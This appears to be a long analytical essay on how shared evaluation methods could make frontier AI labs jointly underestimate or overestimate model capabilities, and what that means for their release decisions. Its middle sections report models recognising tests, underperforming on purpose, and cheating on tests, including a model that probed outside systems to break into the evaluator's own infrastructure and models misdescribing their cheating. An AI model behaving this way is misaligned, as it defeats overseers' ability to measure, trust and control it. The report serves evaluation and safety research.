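Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, show how a new technique can surprise everyone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Extending the trend on that scale from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, and every model that advanced the frontier in that period was a reasoning model. Everyone's forecasts would have been too low at once, whatever tests they used, but this wasn't a joint miss, because the ability arrived with new models.

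Of the cases involving models already on the market, step-by-step prompting fits this explanation best. Greenblatt's ARC-AGI method fits partly, and Meta's hacking test doesn't fit because the missing techniques were already known.

### How alike are the models?

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tested how well a single number can describe a model. They adapted the formula from item response theory, giving each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

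score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the simpler formula. This formula adds a slope, which is high if a benchmark's tasks are all similarly hard, because scores then jump once models reach that level. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The predictions worked well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore usually does well on the others.

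This is weaker evidence that the leading models are alike than it may seem. The models range from Claude 2 and earlier to GPT-5, and almost any measure of overall ability would explain much of the difference between very weak and very strong models, even if the leading ones differed a lot from each other. Epoch AI also ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, so part of the pattern could come from shared testing.

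The exceptions show that labs' models have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can locate photographs, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second factor, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with poor vision and maths.

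Models also differ in which questions they get right. In 2026, researchers compared 21 language models on 16 benchmarks. They calculated that always picking the right model for each question would cut the error rate by 54%, compared with using each benchmark's best model at the same cost. For example, 20 wrong answers out of 100 would fall to about 9.

Judging by the 9 remaining errors, the models seem to share many of their failures, even allowing for the cost limit and for faulty questions. If 21 models each failed on a random 20% of questions, they would almost never all fail on the same one. But a joint miss happens when tests fail to show what models can do, and these figures only describe what the models did in the tests.

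Similarities between models and shared tests can also combine to produce the same error. Meta's prompt led to underestimates of hacking ability in both GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro because both models needed tools and room to reason. If only one of them had needed these things, the prompt would have led to an underestimate of only that model. By contrast, the message limit on the *Proof of Time* test held back Claude models much more than GPT models.

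The leading labs' models are also close in overall ability. In the 2025 data, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equaled about four months of progress. Several labs are therefore likely to reach a new ability at around the same time, and a shared test that can't detect it will often miss it in more than one model.

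### Too little time to test

Good testing is slow. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first chooses a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each main task, about 1,000 runs in total. The runs could finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks turn out to be faulty, and several people have to check suspicious runs. METR can't test every model, and in May 2026 it had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

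Evaluators sometimes get access late. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. The finished model was public by 20 February, when METR added a time horizon for it.

Lack of time probably explains why labs don't build an elaborate scaffold for every benchmark. It is a poor explanation for misses that testers could have avoided in minutes, for instance by adding one sentence to the prompt, as Glazunov and Brand did for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A lab under pressure would have had time for such a change, though it might not have thought of it.

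Nobody seems to have checked whether labs that spend longer testing miss less. The result would be hard to interpret, since those labs may also have better testers.

### Models that recognise the test

A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. If several labs' models did this, they could all appear to lack an ability even if the labs shared no tests.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong recognition of evaluations as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

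Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

But recognising a test is not the same as underperforming on it. GPT-5.5 often suspected Apollo's tests and still answered nearly every question correctly.

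In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) separated a model's recognition that it is being tested from its beliefs about the test. They studied how six models reacted to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six made worse decisions in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

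These results are about safe behaviour, not ability, but they suggest a more innocent reason why a model may score badly on a capability test, which is that it has misunderstood what the testers want.

In a small experiment, the blogger peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured, so the drop is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's findings. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

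There is some evidence that models underperform deliberately. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo designed these situations to test for this behaviour, and found that the goals in a model's instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's view at the time that models could sometimes underperform when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously.

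Developers could better measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model classified 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits as cases where recognising the test had influenced something the model did, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

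Deliberate underperformance also doesn't fit the known cases very well. GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score rose when researchers gave it tools, and models' scores on AISI's hacking tasks rose when they had more tokens. Neither change would remove a model's reason to hold back. Deliberate underperformance may become more plausible as models get better at recognising tests, but for now a poor setup is a simpler explanation for most low scores.

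### When shared tests make scores too high

Shared tests can also make several labs' models look more capable than they are. One cause is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

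This correction concerns one model, so it isn't evidence of a joint overestimate. But METR uses the same tasks for every lab, so a loophole in one task is open to every model. Cheating can also make a result too uncertain to use. When METR left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Models from more than one developer cheat. In the hacking tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked computers that weren't part of the exercise, and some probed the testing software for the answer. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model attempting it kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

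More capable models didn't cheat more often, and the methods varied widely from model to model. A loophole in a shared test may therefore raise one lab's score and leave another's unchanged. The models' own accounts were also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about it. AISI has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected its published figures. It worries that pressure to work faster could make these checks harder, so lack of time can make scores too high as well as too low.

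Cheating may be declining. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that also holds when the models don't suspect a test, scores should need smaller corrections. It may not, because Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it knew someone was measuring its behaviour. METR has warned that if bad behaviour seems to disappear from future models, they may only have learned to hide it.

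Contamination can raise scores too, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and a public benchmark can end up in every developer's training data. OpenAI advises evaluators to check whether a model can reproduce a task's details before solving it, and to use private or new tasks, though a benchmark is harder to keep private when many labs share it.

Training on similar tasks can have a milder version of the same effect. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, most of them from hacking contests. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training on similar contests. The post doesn't claim that any developer did this. It also suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have failed all six tasks because Anthropic was cautious about teaching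 it to hack. A small set of shared tasks can therefore make a model look more or less capable than it is, and METR has since enlarged its set.

People can also read too much into an accurate score. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they have clear instructions and a program can check the result. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. The human times METR uses are probably too long, because its contractors knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. A model with a 10-hour time horizon may therefore be unable to do much of what an experienced employee does in 10 hours.

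Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose a model can do 60 of 100 tasks without cheating. A low token limit stops it on 15 of them, but it passes 10 of the other 40 by cheating. Its recorded score is 55, which is close to the true 60. If the evaluator stops counting the tasks it cheated on but keeps the token limit, the score falls to 45, so the correction makes the estimate worse. METR guards against this by checking both whether the model reward hacked and whether it had enough tokens.

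### How researchers could separate the explanations

No study has yet measured how much shared testing methods contribute to labs missing the same ability. Researchers could start with a table of abilities that somebody eventually found, showing which labs had missed each one and what setup each lab had used. A hypothetical table might show that labs A and B used the same scaffold, while C and D each built their own.

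| Ability | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a web browser | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| Designing a laboratory protocol | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Taking over a company network | Found | Found | Missed | Found |

The browser row suggests that the common scaffold caused the miss. The protocol row points to something that affected all the labs, such as a missing technique or an ability that is hard to detect. Lab C's failure on the network looks like its own mistake. A real table would need many more rows, as well as each lab's testing time and its model's strength, and labs don't publish enough to fill it in. Labs that share a scaffold may also be alike in other ways.

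Rerunning old models would help show whether a lab missed an ability because it tested poorly or because the necessary techniques didn't exist yet. Researchers could test a model with its original setup, then with the best setup that uses only techniques published before its release, and then with today's best setup. If the ability first appears in the second test, the lab could have found it. If it first appears in the third, the technique probably hadn't been developed when the model was released. If it doesn't appear in any test, the model may never have had it.

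Old models suit this kind of test because their training data can't include anything written after they were trained, although testers would have to block their internet access. Researchers have already done parts of the experiment. The CORE-Bench team, for instance, ran four Claude models in an old scaffold and a newer one, but all four models came from the same lab.

Testing for deliberate underperformance would require one more comparison, between a model's scores on a test that looks artificial and on the same test disguised as ordinary work. Such a disguise is possible, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI did little better than chance in one experiment at telling simulated coding sessions from real ones.

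The most direct experiment would use labs with different methods but equally strong models. Four such labs could each test all four labs' models with their own setup, for 16 combinations. If one setup misses an ability in all four models, the setup is at fault. If all four setups miss it in only one model, that model probably lacks the ability or hides it unusually well. Glazunov and Brand's comparison of Naptime with Meta's prompt was a small version of this experiment, with two setups and four models.

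The computing would be affordable. If a set of long hacking tests costs about $3,550 per model, as estimated from AISI's figures, all 16 combinations would cost about $57,000. Persuading competing labs to share their models and methods would be harder.

The results would let researchers estimate how much sharing contributes. Suppose each lab misses, on average, 45% of its model's abilities. If two labs' misses were unrelated, both would miss about 20% of the abilities their models have in common. If the experiment found that both missed 30% when they used different setups and 40% when they used the same one, sharing would account for 10 of the 40 points, or a quarter of the joint misses. Another 10 points would come from everything else that makes labs fail together, such as similar models and abilities that are hard to detect, and the remaining 20 would be coincidence. These numbers are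 invented, and nobody has published the measurements needed to replace them.

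## What shared readings do to release decisions

Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs and how much more testing to do. A score that is too low can therefore lead them to release a model with weak safeguards and make the mistake harder to find.

### From a low score to a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that might reach a new threshold goes through a set of automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are too low, the group can conclude that the model doesn't have High capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

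Low scores give the group less reason to ask for a deep dive, which is more likely than another automated test to show that the scores were too low. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release only if a model reaches the High level.

The error can also spread to later models. If OpenAI has rated a model below High, it usually requires no extra safeguards for smaller or fine-tuned versions, unless it has reason to think their abilities have increased significantly. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar shortcut, in which a developer clears a new model by showing it is less capable than one already judged safe. If the judgement about the older model was wrong, the new one may be dangerous too. The mistake matters less if the older model had strong safeguards and the new one gets the same.

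Discovering an ability late can matter even before release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company started to monitor all use of Astra with tools only in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability. Before that, it had required monitoring only for some training and evaluations. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

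### How the labs' rules deal with underestimates

OpenAI's framework requires testers to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. They should use its highest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, and should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound and reassesses its tests "as needed" when elicitation techniques improve, but the framework sets no deadline for reassessment.

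In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a similar rule, that testers should match the effort it expects from attackers. In a review of its first year of testing, described in its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers. Wei and colleagues had published step-by-step prompting more than two years earlier. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but the admission shows that a leading lab can leave out a well-known technique. Anthropic also doubled the maximum time between rounds of testing, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation.

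Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it starts using one internally that could pose much greater risks. A much better scaffold for an existing model meets neither condition, so a new assessment might have to wait for the next scheduled report.

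Google DeepMind relies on early-warning tests, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes as a way to detect that a model is approaching a critical capability level before it gets there. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The newsletter Frontier Risk considers this an improvement, but objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

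OpenAI adds a safety margin by treating a model as over a threshold whenever it can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It describes this rule in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal obligations. The rule worked for Astra because OpenAI knew it was uncertain. It would help much less if several labs got low scores from the same faulty test, since each might believe it had ruled the ability out. An early-warning test with the same fault wouldn't warn them either.

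### Why past gaps are a poor guide to safety margins

Anthropic's first policy included a fixed margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. Tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still that far below a threshold.

A sixfold margin is small compared with the gains Davidson and colleagues found. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. A fivefold gain would use up nearly all of the margin, and a twentyfold gain would put the model at more than three times the threshold. Two techniques with fivefold gains could do the same if their effects multiplied.

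In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model. One set of its tests had not been designed to establish the margin, and the company had concluded that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large a margin should be. The change seems reasonable, since a precise margin based on little evidence could create false confidence, but informal estimates are harder for outsiders to check.

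A lab could instead base its margin on the elicitation gaps it has measured. Suppose these were 4, 7, 9 and 12 percentage points, and the lab therefore adds a margin of 15 points to every score. Its threshold is 50 tasks out of 100. A new model completes 33, which becomes 48 with the margin, so the lab clears the model. A new scaffold then adds 25 points, and the model completes 58.

Four past gaps are weak evidence about the next one. If all five come from the same distribution, the next has a one in five chance of being the largest. With nine past gaps, the chance is still one in ten, and the past gaps don't show how much larger the next one could be. The real chance is probably higher, because newer models often gain more from the same improvement.

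No reasonable margin would cover the largest known gaps. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of hacking tests by 69 points. If a lab with a threshold of 50 added 69 points to every score, even a model that completed no tasks would count as dangerous. Labs can do better by looking for signs that a particular score is too low, such as a capability curve that is still rising.

Larger margins also do little to stop labs from failing together. If four labs each use a 15-point margin and a new scaffold raises all of their models' scores by 25 points, every lab's margin will be too small.

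### What four negative results are worth

Suppose four labs have models so similar that either all the models have some dangerous ability or none do. Before any testing, the chance that they have it is 20%. Each lab's evaluation misses the ability 30% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm.

In 1,000 such situations, the models would have the ability in 200. One lab's evaluation would miss it in 60 of these and correctly find nothing in the other 800, so after one negative result, the chance that the models have the ability is:

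60 / (60 + 800) ≈ 7%

If the four evaluations are independent, they all miss the ability in only 0.81% of the 200 cases, or about 1.6:

1.6 / (1.6 + 800) ≈ 0.2%

But if all four evaluations share a fault and always miss the ability together, the other three results add no information, and the chance is still 7%. Anyone who treats the results as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 35.

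Real evaluations are probably somewhere in between. The table splits each lab's 30% miss rate into a shared fault, which makes all four labs miss the ability, and faults that are independent across labs.

| Part of the 30% due to a shared fault | Chance that all four miss the ability | Chance that the models have it after four negative results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 points | 3.6% | 0.9% |
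| 15 points | 15.1% | 3.6% |
| All 30 points | 30% | 7.0% |

Even if a shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each lab's misses, the remaining risk is more than four times as high as it would be with independent tests.

A lab relies mostly on its own tests, so it may never make this mistake. But a government could easily make it when deciding whether to regulate, and so could a fifth lab that used the others' results to judge its own similar model.

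By contrast, in this example, which has no false alarms, a positive result at one lab shows that all four models have the ability. Real tests can give false alarms, but when one lab adds safeguards because of a worrying result, labs with similar models still have good reason to check again.

### The biological-risk decisions of 2025

In 2025, three labs reported higher biological risk within about ten weeks. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse and theft, because the model might have dangerous abilities. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. On 1 August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that it had reached an early-warning level for help with biological and other weapons. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days later and treated it as High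 too.

The table lists the biology and chemistry tests for four of that year's models, as Reed and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute describe them. The first three dates are the dates of the labs' reports.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Developer's conclusion | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | o3 | Not yet High | Virology, lab protocols, tacit knowledge, long-form questions on biological threats |
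| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards needed | Virology, LAB-Bench, long virology tasks, bioweapons knowledge, creative and computational biology |
| 27 June | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the early-warning level | Virology, LAB-Bench, WMDP |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | Treated as High | o3's four tests, a new troubleshooting test, SecureBio's outside tests |

The simplest explanation is that the models became more capable at about the same time. The leading models that year were within about four months of each other in overall ability, so a gap of ten weeks between decisions is not surprising. The labs also used mostly different tests. Anthropic, for example, ran both benchmarks and an experiment on how much its model helped people.

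The scores don't fit well with another possible explanation, that shared tests led the labs to act together. On the easier version of the virology test, o3 scored no higher than o1, and OpenAI didn't treat either as High. Reed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than human experts on three of their six tests and possibly about as well on the other three, yet Google DeepMind put it below the early-warning level. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version. Still, if high scores on shared tests had been enough to trigger a decision, at least one of these models should probably have triggered it.

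The labs may have influenced each other in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI have very similar thresholds, as both ask whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background create a known kind of weapon. After Anthropic acted in May, its rivals may have found it harder to justify doing nothing. But OpenAI had already stated in its report on o3 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, so it was not simply following Anthropic.

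The decisions therefore seem more likely to have resulted from the models reaching this level at around the same time than from shared tests. But shared tests may help explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't act sooner. On SecureBio's harder version of the virology test, o1 and o3 both scored above the expert average and above 31%, the score OpenAI now uses to represent its High threshold.

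OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used the easier version of the test in spring 2025. Anthropic used the harder one and acted first. This fits the idea that the easier version delayed the other two labs, but it is only one case, and Anthropic also had different tests and a different model. A single test also might not have changed OpenAI's decision.

### Do the labs' reports support their decisions?

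In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that the labs' evaluation reports mostly didn't support their claims that their models were safe. His main complaint was that labs published strong results without explaining why those results didn't indicate danger. OpenAI's o3 matched or greatly outperformed human experts on three of its four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, without explaining what result would have changed that conclusion.

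Stein-Perlman made similar objections about the other two labs. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave six multiple-choice scores with no human comparison. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 below its biological threshold and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous. Anthropic had said of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger, but it didn't repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models.

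The hacking results had the same problem. OpenAI based its conclusion partly on its models not doing well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of Anthropic's three simulated network tests, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better on the three but did not give Opus 4's scores.

These objections don't show that the decisions were wrong. A model can answer questions better than an expert and still fail to help a novice in a laboratory, and labs may have private evidence or good reasons to withhold details about weapons. Stein-Perlman accepts that some of the practices may be justified but argues that labs should explain them. A later study by Reed and colleagues supports part of the criticism. It examined three reports and found that none stated concretely what would have disproved its conclusions.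 Before publishing, Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the labs' safety teams and invited corrections.

This lack of explanation also makes shared errors harder to detect. If four labs report negative results without saying which tests mattered most, outsiders can't tell whether the remaining risk is closer to 0.2% or 7%.

The labs have since answered part of the criticism in their documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives a score that represents the High threshold on each of four biology tests, which is close to what Stein-Perlman wanted. Anthropic must now explain its reasoning about each kind of threat in its risk reports and state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It also intends to get public reviews from outside experts, but requires them only when a report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out important information.

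Labs still leave a lot to judgement. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, instead of relying only on its conclusion about the threshold.

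### Correcting an error after release

A lab that discovers it underestimated a model can still reduce the danger if the model runs on the lab's own computers. It can block certain requests, limit some features to trusted customers, monitor use more closely or withdraw the model. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. In 2024, Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers quickly whenever someone found a way around them, and to change the model's instructions if a full fix took longer.

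OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. If the record lists better scaffolds as one such change, for instance, staff will know to retest the model when they appear.

But a lab can't undo what has already happened. Someone may have used the model to find software flaws or saved its instructions for growing a virus. The lab also has to notice the error, which is hard with abilities that users are unlikely to recognise or report. If several labs made the same mistake, restricting one model may achieve little, because people who want to misuse it can switch to another. A lab that finds such an error can do much more good by warning the others.

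Downloaded weights are much harder to deal with, because the developer can't recall copies already on other people's computers. It can stop distributing the model and publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. They can run it without the developer's classifiers and fine-tune it not to refuse. They can also keep building better scaffolds for it, so an underestimate at release may become more serious over time.

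This is a good reason to require stronger evidence before releasing a model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum lists the ease of reversing a release among the factors in deciding when to test. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights of an existing model counts as a significant change and may require a new assessment, even if the hosted version was safe enough.

Underestimating an open model can also weaken other labs' safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable protections. OpenAI must confirm that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If a lab underestimates a model and releases its weights with few protections, other labs could argue that strict safeguards on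 their own models no longer make much difference, since anyone can already download a model with the same ability.
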